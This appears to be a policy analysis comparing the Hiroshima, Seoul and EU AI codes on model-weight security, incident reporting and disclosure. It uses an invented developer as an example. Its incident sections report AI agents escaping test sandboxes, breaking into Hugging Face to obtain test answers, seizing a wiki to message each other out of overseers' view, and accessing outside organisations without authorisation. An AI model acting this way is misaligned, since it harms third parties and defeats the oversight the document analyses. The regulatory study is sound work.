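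The Hiroshima Code is less clear about which weights an organisation should secure. Its aim of preventing "unsanctioned release" implies that an organisation may choose to publish its weights. It would then have no reason to restrict access to them, but should still secure its servers and datasets. The Code has no exemption for weaker models. An organisation could rely on the general principle that its actions should match the risks, but it would probably protect the weights anyway for commercial reasons. Both the Hiroshima and Seoul texts refer to "proprietary" weights, which suggests that they protect the developer's property as well as the public. The EU duty, by contrast, depends only on systemic risk.

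### How the RAND levels disappeared from the duties

RAND's levels had a much larger role in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* than in the final EU Code.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | SL3 | SL3 or equivalent | Defined attackers, no RAND level |
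| State attackers | SL4 or higher encouraged if the company expects them | At least SL4 or equivalent if the company can reasonably foresee them | Part of the Security Goal if the company expects them, no RAND level |
| Measures | Fixed lists | Examples only | Listed measures or effective alternatives |
| Training secrets, such as algorithms | Covered | Covered | Not listed as something to protect |
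| Models weaker than an open one | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

The drafters expected objections to the security level they chose in the second version. In the third, they responded to complaints about prescriptive measures by setting the goal and letting companies decide how to reach it. The final text is a compromise, with specific measures that a company may replace. The only remaining reference to RAND is in Measure 7.3, which cites its report as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security against.

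The change makes little difference for ordinary criminals and human insiders, because RAND defined SL3 as the level that stops OC3 attackers, and the final text still includes those attackers. It mainly weakens the requirements for stopping state attackers. Under the third draft, a company that could foresee an attack by a leading state group had to reach at least SL4 or its equivalent, and an auditor could have compared its security with RAND's published benchmark. The final text still requires the company to stop such attackers if it expects them, but doesn't indicate what level of security that takes.

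The EU Code also dropped most references to "associated assets", such as training code and unpublished algorithms. The Hiroshima Code is now broader on this point, since it mentions algorithms and datasets alongside weights. These assets matter because somebody who steals a better training method can build a comparable model with less computing power.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Knowledge of such algorithms is also harder to protect than weights, because it is in people's heads and can leak in casual conversation. The general measures in Appendix 4, such as access controls on the company network, will protect some of it incidentally.

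### How secure developers are

The public evidence consists mostly of company promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly the EU minimum. Others have made no public security commitments. The report also mentions that attackers infiltrated Microsoft's email systems, although a company with Microsoft's resources should be among the hardest to penetrate. This does not show that anyone reached a model's weights.

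Anthropic has described its security target in more detail than most developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 standard, one of the levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues quote the list of attackers this standard covers, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The list goes slightly beyond the EU Code's minimum for outsiders, but it includes only humans. To meet the Code, Anthropic would also have to protect against its own models.

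The ASL-3 standard does not cover a state that targets Anthropic with new methods. The company wrote that it expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 10% for setting measurable security thresholds, because the company gave a vague estimate of how much to spend on security and no figure that its measures had to reach. An auditor would also have no figure for checking Anthropic's aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts".

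Incidents in 2026 give some evidence about models as insider threats. In September, an OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox and sent messages to a public chatbot. It did not send weights, but sandboxes are the measure that Appendix 4 lists against models that try to copy themselves out.

### Is the minimum too low or too expensive?

The EU minimum is arguably too low for the most capable models, because states can mount attacks that it doesn't cover. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and judged that eight of them were probably beyond any attacker up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer that prepared only for the minimum could leave all eight open. A €1 million budget is also small compared with what one of these models is worth, so a thief has good reason to spend more. AI tools make the problem worse, because ten people with capable AI agents can do more than ten professionals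 could when RAND wrote its definition.

One defence of the minimum is that it is easier to apply. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about what states could do, so a company and a regulator are more likely to agree on whether the company has met the standard. Another defence is that companies may have to exceed the minimum, because the Security Goal must reflect a model's capabilities and the remaining risk of theft must be acceptable. This second defence is good in principle, but it works only if the AI Office is prepared to reject a Security Goal that leaves out states.

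Protection against states is also difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a company could probably reach the third of their five levels without changing beyond recognition. The fourth and fifth involve major trade-offs, such as isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel, and might need government help. Their levels describe the protection of algorithms, which they consider harder to protect than weights, so the restrictions for weights alone should be milder.

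Securing model weights against the most advanced states could place considerable demands on companies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed to withstand attacks by such states, but with limited connectivity and fixed software. A company might be able to serve a finished model under those conditions, but it could hardly develop a new one every few months. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for equipment that leaks electromagnetic signals. Few AI companies have probably had to follow these rules before.

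Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, and that companies may lack the resources or information to protect themselves alone. If the invented developer expects to have a model in 2029 that a state might try to steal, it should probably start securing its buildings and suppliers now. Many signatories could not have met a minimum of SL4 for every model with systemic risk in July 2025. It would have been better to keep the third draft's rule, which applied SL4 only to companies that could foresee such attacks.

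Industry objected to the drafts mainly because it found them too burdensome. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions overly complex and inflexible and warned that they would use up limited resources for managing risk. After publication, the trade association CCIA Europe still found the Code too prescriptive but accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. These complaints are about the Code as a whole, so they are weak evidence that its security measures in particular are too burdensome.

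The EU Code lets small firms submit shorter Model Reports, but Commitment 6 contains no concession of its own for them. For example, a company with 40 employees that trains a model above 10^25 operations on rented chips can manage basic measures, such as encryption and background checks, and can pay another firm to monitor its alerts at night. It cannot control who enters the data centre, so it has to rely on its contract with the cloud provider and ask for evidence that the provider restricts access. Such a company is also the most likely to lack security experts, and so to need the independent review that a larger rival can avoid.

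## Reporting incidents

If a developer loses its weights or finds that its model has done serious harm in some other way, only the EU Code specifies whom it should tell, what it should tell them and how quickly. The Seoul Commitments do not use the word "incident". In the preamble, the companies affirm the practice "to work toward information sharing", but do not specify what information, with whom or by when. Two of the actions in the G7's Hiroshima Code mention incidents, but they set no deadline, form or required recipient.

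### What each text requires

In Hiroshima action 2, which covers monitoring after release, the G7 encourages organisations to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". Read literally, this wording excludes incidents that staff discover themselves and nobody reports, though a sensible organisation would record those too.

Under action 4 of the Hiroshima Code, organisations should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, including with industry, governments, civil society and academia. Because organisations need only work towards these goals, a developer could arguably satisfy the first sentence of action 4 by joining an industry group that exchanges safety information, even if it never tells the group about an incident of its own.

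However, action 4 covers a broad range of subjects, including security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to circumvent safeguards. It applies at any point in a system's life, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

In Commitment 9 of the EU Code, signatories commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. The differences are easiest to see side by side:

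| | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents", undefined | None specified | "Serious incidents", a term from the AI Act |
| Recipient | Other developers, governments, academia, civil society and the public, partly "as appropriate" | None specified | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| First report | No deadline | No deadline | Within 2 to 15 days |
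| Contents | Not specified | Not specified | Nine items |
| Records | Encouraged | Not mentioned | Required, for at least five years |
| Near misses | Arguably among the risks to share | Not mentioned | Developers take them into account but do not report them separately |

An EU signatory also has to look for incidents. It must consider the Code's methods for monitoring a released model and review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell customers and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the company or the authorities. Without these duties, a company could delay its reporting deadlines indefinitely by not looking for incidents, because the deadlines start only when it knows its model was involved.

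### The EU deadlines

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets four deadlines for the first report, depending on the harm. The examples in the last column involve the invented developer's model.

| Harm | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Criminals use the model to wreck the control system of a power grid |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | An intruder copies the weights |
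| Death of a person | 10 days | A patient dies after a clinic follows the model's advice on a dose |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Recruitment software built on the model unlawfully rejects mothers |

The Code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a stolen model than for reporting a death, probably because the thief can do more damage while the authorities wait. A developer must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. The Code allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define these.

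The day counts apply only to signatories. A company such as Meta, which has not signed, must still follow Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires a report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Meta could argue that seven days was a reasonable time to investigate a breach, but the AI Office might well reply that Meta's competitors had promised to report breaches within five.

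### A theft in April 2027

Suppose the invented developer learns on Monday 5 April 2027, five weeks after the launch, that an intruder has copied its weights. If it files its first report on the last permitted day and resolves the matter on 1 June, the dates are:

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2027 | The developer learns of the theft |
| 10 April 2027 | First report due (five days) |
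| 8 May 2027 | Update due (four weeks after the first report) |
| 1 June 2027 | The developer resolves the incident |
| 31 July 2027 | Final report due (60 days after resolution) |

10 April is a Saturday, but the developer would be unwise to wait until Monday, because these deadlines are in days, while the deadline for giving the AI Office access to a safety framework is in business days. Even a report on 10 April would be late if, on 2 April, the developer's security team already had good reason to suspect the theft. A strong suspicion triggers the duty to report, so the five days should then run from that date.

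The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. After five days the developer may know only that somebody used an engineer's password in late March. It reports that and records which details it does not have yet. It could also recommend that the AI Office warn cloud companies to watch for customers running the stolen model.

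The final report must also include a root cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring that seem connected to the incident. The root cause analysis includes a description of the model outputs that led to the incident, which is a poor fit for a theft because the model may have produced none. The developer would have to concentrate on the safeguards that failed.

An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The developer cannot recover every copy of its stolen weights, but by 1 June it could still have replaced its passwords, closed the route the thief used and reassessed the model's risks on the assumption that somebody is running it without safeguards.

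The company judges for itself when an incident is resolved, and that judgment determines when the four-weekly updates end and when the final report is due. If the company kept a case open for a year, the AI Office would receive about 13 updates and no final report in that time. The Office might still learn as much, because each update must add any required information that has become available, including the root cause once the company knows it.

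A second incident can have a shorter reporting deadline than the first. If investigators discover on 20 April that a thief has used a stolen model to wreck a water company's control system, the developer has until 22 April to report the disruption. The EU Code lets a signatory combine "similar" incidents in one report, but a theft and an attack on a water supply are not obviously similar. If the thief also took customers' personal data, data protection law may require separate notifications.

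The developer must keep each record for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later. If it writes the final report on 31 July 2027, it must keep that report until 31 July 2032.

Under the Hiroshima Code, a developer that discovers a theft by an intruder should respond to it and work towards telling others about it, perhaps by warning rival developers about the intruder's method. The Code sets no deadline for doing so. Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer could arguably tell nobody, although it could then hardly claim to be working towards information sharing.

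### Near misses

The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose that in March, a month before the theft, somebody obtains an engineer's password, but a second login check keeps them out. The developer doesn't have to report this to the AI Office, but it must consider the attempt when it next searches for risks. If the attempt likely indicates that the model's risks are unacceptable, the developer must also reassess its safety framework before the yearly reassessment is due.

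Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that a near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report, and that the AI Act does not mention near misses. The Code therefore sets a high bar for reporting and a lower one for tracking.

The AI Office may hear about a near miss only after something worse has happened. If the April thief used the same weakness as the March attempt, the attempt belongs in the final report as part of a pattern. The developer can include it only if someone recorded it at the time. This is why signatories recognise in recital (j) that they need to collect information before a serious incident. By the time they learn of an incident, the relevant logs may be scattered or overwritten.

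### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known real case began in summer 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. Agents built on the two models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

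The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a European Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. The quoted remark doesn't include the date or contents of OpenAI's notice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story whose URL describes the notification as made "under AI Act".

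The three texts applied to the break-in in different ways:

- The Seoul Commitments required no report. OpenAI did share information, through its announcement, a technical report and a 40-minute talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.
- Action 2 of the Hiroshima Code fits poorly because it concerns incidents after deployment. Action 4 covers the whole life of a system, and OpenAI's disclosures to the public and the Commission are the kind of sharing it describes.
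- Under the EU Code, if it applied, a cyberattack on another company was a serious cybersecurity breach, with five days for the first report.

Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline depends on when it realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face. If it found out on 16 July, when Hugging Face made the attack public, a report on 21 July was just in time. If it knew before then, the deadline was earlier. A brief private notice might not have been enough, because the first report has to cover all seven items as far as the company knows them.

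The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team had already seen models reach the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

If nothing serious happened outside the company in May, the first escape was a near miss. The EU Code would not have required OpenAI to report it, but the escape was a good reason to reassess the safety framework, and any full account of the root cause should include it. The Hiroshima Code arguably covers the escape more directly, as a dangerous unintended capability that developers should share information about. However, they should do so only "as appropriate", so OpenAI could still have withheld the information.

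### Did the AI Act require a report?

The legal argument is partly about what counts as a serious incident. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
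- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the AI Act's term "serious incident" "abstract" and says Commission guidance makes it more concrete. That guidance is about Article 73, which covers AI systems, so it helps clarify the outcomes listed in the definition but not which models Article 55 applies to.

The Hugging Face case does not clearly fit any of the four. Nobody died, and a site for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The intrusion into 41 servers and the copying of private code could count as serious harm to property if "property" includes data and the cost of cleaning up. The case might also qualify as a breach of data protection duties, but *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that no customer data was stolen. The monitor classes the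 case as an incident because the malfunction led directly to an attack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, but this label has no effect under the AI Act.

The EU Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the Act's four outcomes. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. On a narrow reading, a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four outcomes, and the Code merely shortens the deadline. The invented developer would then not have to report on 10 April unless the theft counted as serious harm to property. That would largely defeat the purpose of a five-day warning about stolen weights. Given the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk, signatories should follow the broader reading, under which a breach is reportable even without one of those outcomes. It is less certain that the Commission could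 fine a company on that basis, because fines are for infringing the Act.

The other dispute is over whether the Act covers testing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank CEP, doubts that it covered the break-in. His reasons are that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and calls it a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service.

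The Commission accepts the exemption but interprets it more narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, quotes an unnamed official: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares the case to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack also affected customers in the EU.

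*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One argument for that conclusion is that the case involved two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, testing it was not testing "before" release, and OpenAI had reporting duties for it. An attack by the research model alone would be a harder case. The Commission could still point to Article 55, which refers to "serious incidents" without requiring that a marketed model caused them. But that general phrase is a weak basis for overriding an express exemption in another article.

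The comparison with a virus is a good argument for changing the law, but a less persuasive interpretation of it. Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and an attack on a stranger's servers is arguably no longer testing, but that does not mean an unreleased model has entered the market. Küsters notes that companies by definition run their most demanding tests before release, so the gap covers the period when surprises are most likely. He points to aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights, and wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing.

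The Code may cover incidents earlier in a model's life than the Act does. Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. If the thief had taken the invented developer's weights in January 2027 instead of April, the promise would already have covered the model, which was on its way to the EU market. The developer would have broken the Code by staying silent until the March launch, even if a court later found that the Act's reporting duty had not yet begun.

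American law might not have filled the gap. Arnold and Llerena examine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which share a definition of "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They doubt that the break-in met all these conditions. They argue that companies should report model theft and loss of control before any harm results, because the authorities would already know about an incident that caused mass casualties. They would accept a short notice first and details later, which is roughly how the EU Code works.

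### A report with no obvious legal basis

OpenAI has also filed a report with the Commission on an incident with even less visible harm. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing that month but would not say when it arrived.

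Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown measurable harm. Hennis finds no obvious match between the case and the Act's four outcomes. If none applies, the Code sets no deadline, because each of its deadlines depends on a type of harm. OpenAI may have reported anyway because a narrow definition of an incident would have been hard to reconcile with its public promise of better disclosure. The Code makes it easier to report in doubtful cases, since signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

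The hypothetical developer would do well to follow this example if one of its internal models escapes from a test. Reporting the escape takes some staff time and will probably bring questions. If the Commission's view of the law prevails, a developer that stays silent may face a fine for late reporting as well as questions about the escape.

The wiki also exposed a weakness that reporting deadlines cannot fix, because a company can only report incidents it has noticed. The activity dated from the spring, and OpenAI's monitoring did not detect it.

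### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Anthropic informed the Commission before the incidents became public, but that does not show whether it filed a report under Commitment 9. Its case raises the same doubt about the testing exemption. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a blog post from December 2026, also mentions agents from Google and Meta that have since escaped their test environments.

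OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin reports, citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

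According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and how well developers can monitor their models. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. Uuk lists the subjects:

- how many incidents there had been;
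- where they had affected the EU;
- how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first three questions overlap with what a report under Commitment 9 should already contain, at least for the incidents a company has reported. The question about numbers goes further because the answer would reveal incidents that the company had decided were not serious or not covered. The fourth question helps show how reliable the other answers are, since companies depend on monitoring to find incidents.

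The Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If it opened formal proceedings, it would have to explain in a legal document why an escape from a test falls under the AI Act, and the two companies could contest that explanation.

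## Informing the public and the authorities

Besides reporting incidents, developers have to explain what their models can do and how they manage the risks, usually before anything goes wrong. Under the Hiroshima Code, they explain this mainly to the public. Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promised to explain it to the public and, in more detail, to trusted actors such as their home governments. Signatories of the EU Code give most of this information to the AI Office. Companies that build products on a model also need information, but only EU signatories promise to answer these companies' questions within a fixed time.

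| Audience | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A transparency report for every significant release | Capabilities and limitations, and how the company keeps its commitments, with exceptions | Summaries of the safety framework and Model Report, where necessary for systemic risk |
| Governments | Relevant authorities, "as appropriate" | More detail for home governments, "as appropriate" | The full framework and Model Report for the AI Office, and more on request |
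| Companies that build on the model | Reports clear enough for them to use | No separate duty | Documentation, and answers to further questions within 14 days |

### Reports for the public

Under Hiroshima action 3, organisations should publish a transparency report for each significant new release and keep it up to date. The G7 suggests including red-teaming results, the model's significant limitations, its effects on society, and details of evaluations for safety, security and human rights risks. These are only examples, so an organisation could leave one out, but the report should still contain "meaningful information" that users can understand.

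A thorough model card or system card can meet this duty. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analysed 20 organisations' answers to the first Hiroshima questionnaire. It found that companies that serve consumers publish such cards, while those that sell to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A contract doesn't satisfy action 3, even if it contains everything the customer needs to know, because the public can't read it.

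The invented developer's report of 1 March 2027 should therefore include the model's score of 56% on simulated cyberattacks and its bias against job applicants with career breaks. It does not have to explain how the model carried out each attack. Action 3 does not expressly exempt dangerous details, but the G7 left organisations enough discretion over the report's contents to publish the score without the attack methods.

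In the preamble of the text held by AGORA, the Seoul companies commit to publicly reporting their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, with no stated exceptions. In paragraph VII, they also commit to telling the public how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

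It is unclear whether that last phrase applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, a company may withhold anything that increases risk even slightly. Almost any fact about a model's weaknesses could help some attacker a little, so this reading would let companies disclose almost nothing. It makes more sense to weigh both kinds of harm against the benefit of publishing.

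Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so.

Under Measure 10.2 of the EU Code, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code exempts "similarly safe or safer models" from this duty.

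The better reading of Measure 10.2 is that a summary is necessary when outsiders could use it to reduce the risk. Hospitals and power companies, for example, could use a general account of the invented model's hacking abilities to decide how urgently to improve their defences, so the developer should publish one. The case is weaker for a danger that only the developer can reduce, such as a model copying itself within the company's own data centre. A signatory could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report, but then the measure would have no effect, and the drafters would have had no reason to exempt similarly safe models from it.

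### Does the strictest text promise the public least?

The EU Code calls for less public disclosure of a model's risks and test results than the other two texts. The Hiroshima Code calls for a public report on every significant release, and the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promised transparency unless an exception applies. Under the EU Code, a company has to publish only if it concludes that publication is necessary.

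Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The other texts don't guarantee the public this document. Because the duty comes from the Act, it applies whether or not a company has signed the Code, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. A newspaper might use the summary to look for signs that a developer trained on its articles, but a hospital would learn nothing from it about the risk of an attack.

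The table shows who would learn what about the invented model.

| Information | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of 56% on the cyber test | The public | The public, unless an exception applies | The AI Office; the public might see a general description |
| The bias against career breaks | The public | The public, if the company considers it a significant limitation | The AI Office, if it is relevant to systemic risk; customers, if they need it |
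| The content of the training data | Not among the suggested contents of the report | Not mentioned | The public, in summary |
| Plans for the model over the next six months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The AI Office |

The Hiroshima and Seoul texts do not guarantee public disclosure either. xAI promised at Seoul to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but it later released Grok 4 without a model card, and no authority could make it keep its promise. The EU Code's wording is weaker, but the AI Office could ask a signatory why it considered a summary unnecessary. Companies can also publish more than the Code requires, as OpenAI did with the public summary of its EU framework.

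A good reason to let a regulator see more than the public is that a company will describe the weak points of its safeguards more candidly if criminals and competitors cannot read the description. However, outsiders then cannot check the AI Office's judgement. If the Office accepted a poor test as evidence that a model was safe, independent researchers would have no published result to dispute. A public summary with the main scores and test methods would reduce this problem, but the Code requires only "high-level descriptions".

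### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report is the main document that signatories give the AI Office about a model. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the company. Besides the justification for accepting the risks and the evidence from tests, it contains information that companies seldom publish in full:

- how the company intends the model to behave, including which topics it should refuse, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions, and its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts;
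- how the company has used the model and expects people to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models;
- how large each systemic risk is with the safeguards in place, compared with the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ;
- developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient training technique.

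The drafters give a chain of thought that has become harder for humans to read as one example of the last item. A complete Model Report should therefore already contain much of the answer to the Commission's November question about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, at least for the model it covers.

A company can cover several models in one report if it cannot explain its work on one without referring to the others. It can also refer to information it has already given the AI Office.

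For the invented developer, the main dates are:

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The AI Office gets access to the full Model Report, or to an interim one |
| 22 March 2027 | Last day for the full report if the developer delays it |
| 1 September 2027 | Latest date for the first six-monthly update |
| 1 March 2037 | End of the minimum period for keeping the supporting documentation |

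The developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must then provide an interim report without delay, containing its justification for accepting the risks, its account of how it decided to proceed, and any changes in the wider risks. The interim report need not include the full test results, the random samples or the description of the security measures. Customers could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the developer's conclusions but not most of the evidence for them.

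The developer must make the six-monthly update only for models that are among its most capable on the market. It can also skip the update if the model has not changed or counts as similarly safe for every identified risk, or if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month. For example, if the developer plans to launch a more capable successor on 20 September, it does not have to update the March model's report on 1 September. If it then postpones the launch until November, this exemption no longer applies.

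Some events require an earlier update. Suppose the developer releases a version on 14 June 2027 that can work alone for eight hours instead of one. The developer has to complete a new risk assessment and update the report before the release, and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. If it does so on 14 June, the next six-monthly update is due by 14 December. The theft of the weights in April would probably also require an update, because the original justification presumably assumed that nobody could run the model without its safeguards. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for that update.

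The company gives the AI Office some material only on request, such as a detailed description of the model's architecture and of how the model fits into AI systems. The company may keep its records of key risk decisions in different places and compile them when asked.

### Other governments

Under Seoul paragraph VII, the invented developer should share with trusted actors, including its home government, the details that it cannot publish. Its home government is the US government, because the text refers to where a company has its headquarters, not where it sells. The words "as appropriate" let the developer decide what to send, and the text sets no deadline or form.

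The US government and the AI Office could therefore receive different information. Suppose the developer works with a US government laboratory to test the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and US law makes the results secret. The developer can discuss the results with the US government but must remove them from the Model Report. The AI Office would have to judge the risk without some of the most relevant evidence, although the rest of the report should make it clear that evidence is missing.

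Hiroshima action 4 covers "relevant public authorities", a wider term than home governments. A developer could send its evaluation reports, one of the G7's examples of information to share, to the authorities of every country where it sells the model, or send them to none and argue that sharing was not appropriate.

### What customers can find out

The most useful EU document for companies that build on a model is the Model Documentation Form, in the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice. The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, which are businesses that put a model into their own AI systems. Signatories do not have to use the form, but they must have documented all the information in it when they place the model on the market.

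| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them, in about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) | To at least two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |

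Signatories should give downstream providers their part of the information without being asked. The authorities get theirs only if the AI Office requests it, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Each request must be limited to what is strictly necessary. The AI Office therefore receives the Model Report automatically but must request the more ordinary facts on the form, some of which also appear in the report.

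Businesses can also request additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must publish contact details for such requests and answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, though they can still protect trade secrets.

This duty could help recruitment firms that want to use the invented model to rank job applicants. If one of them asks on 12 April 2027 whether the model treats career breaks unfairly, the developer should answer by 26 April. It can't refuse just because it decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk, since the transparency chapter covers a model's limitations in general. That partly addresses civil society groups' fear that providers would tell customers nothing about risks they had not selected. But the firm has to know enough to ask, whereas a good public report under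 Hiroshima action 3 would have disclosed the bias without a request.

The EU Code's transparency chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information on the form. Signatories must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market, so a regulator could still check what the developer told its first customers.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

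The report to the OECD describes how an organisation manages AI risks in general, while the transparency report under action 3 covers a particular release. The invented developer therefore cannot use its answers to the OECD in place of its March report on the new model.

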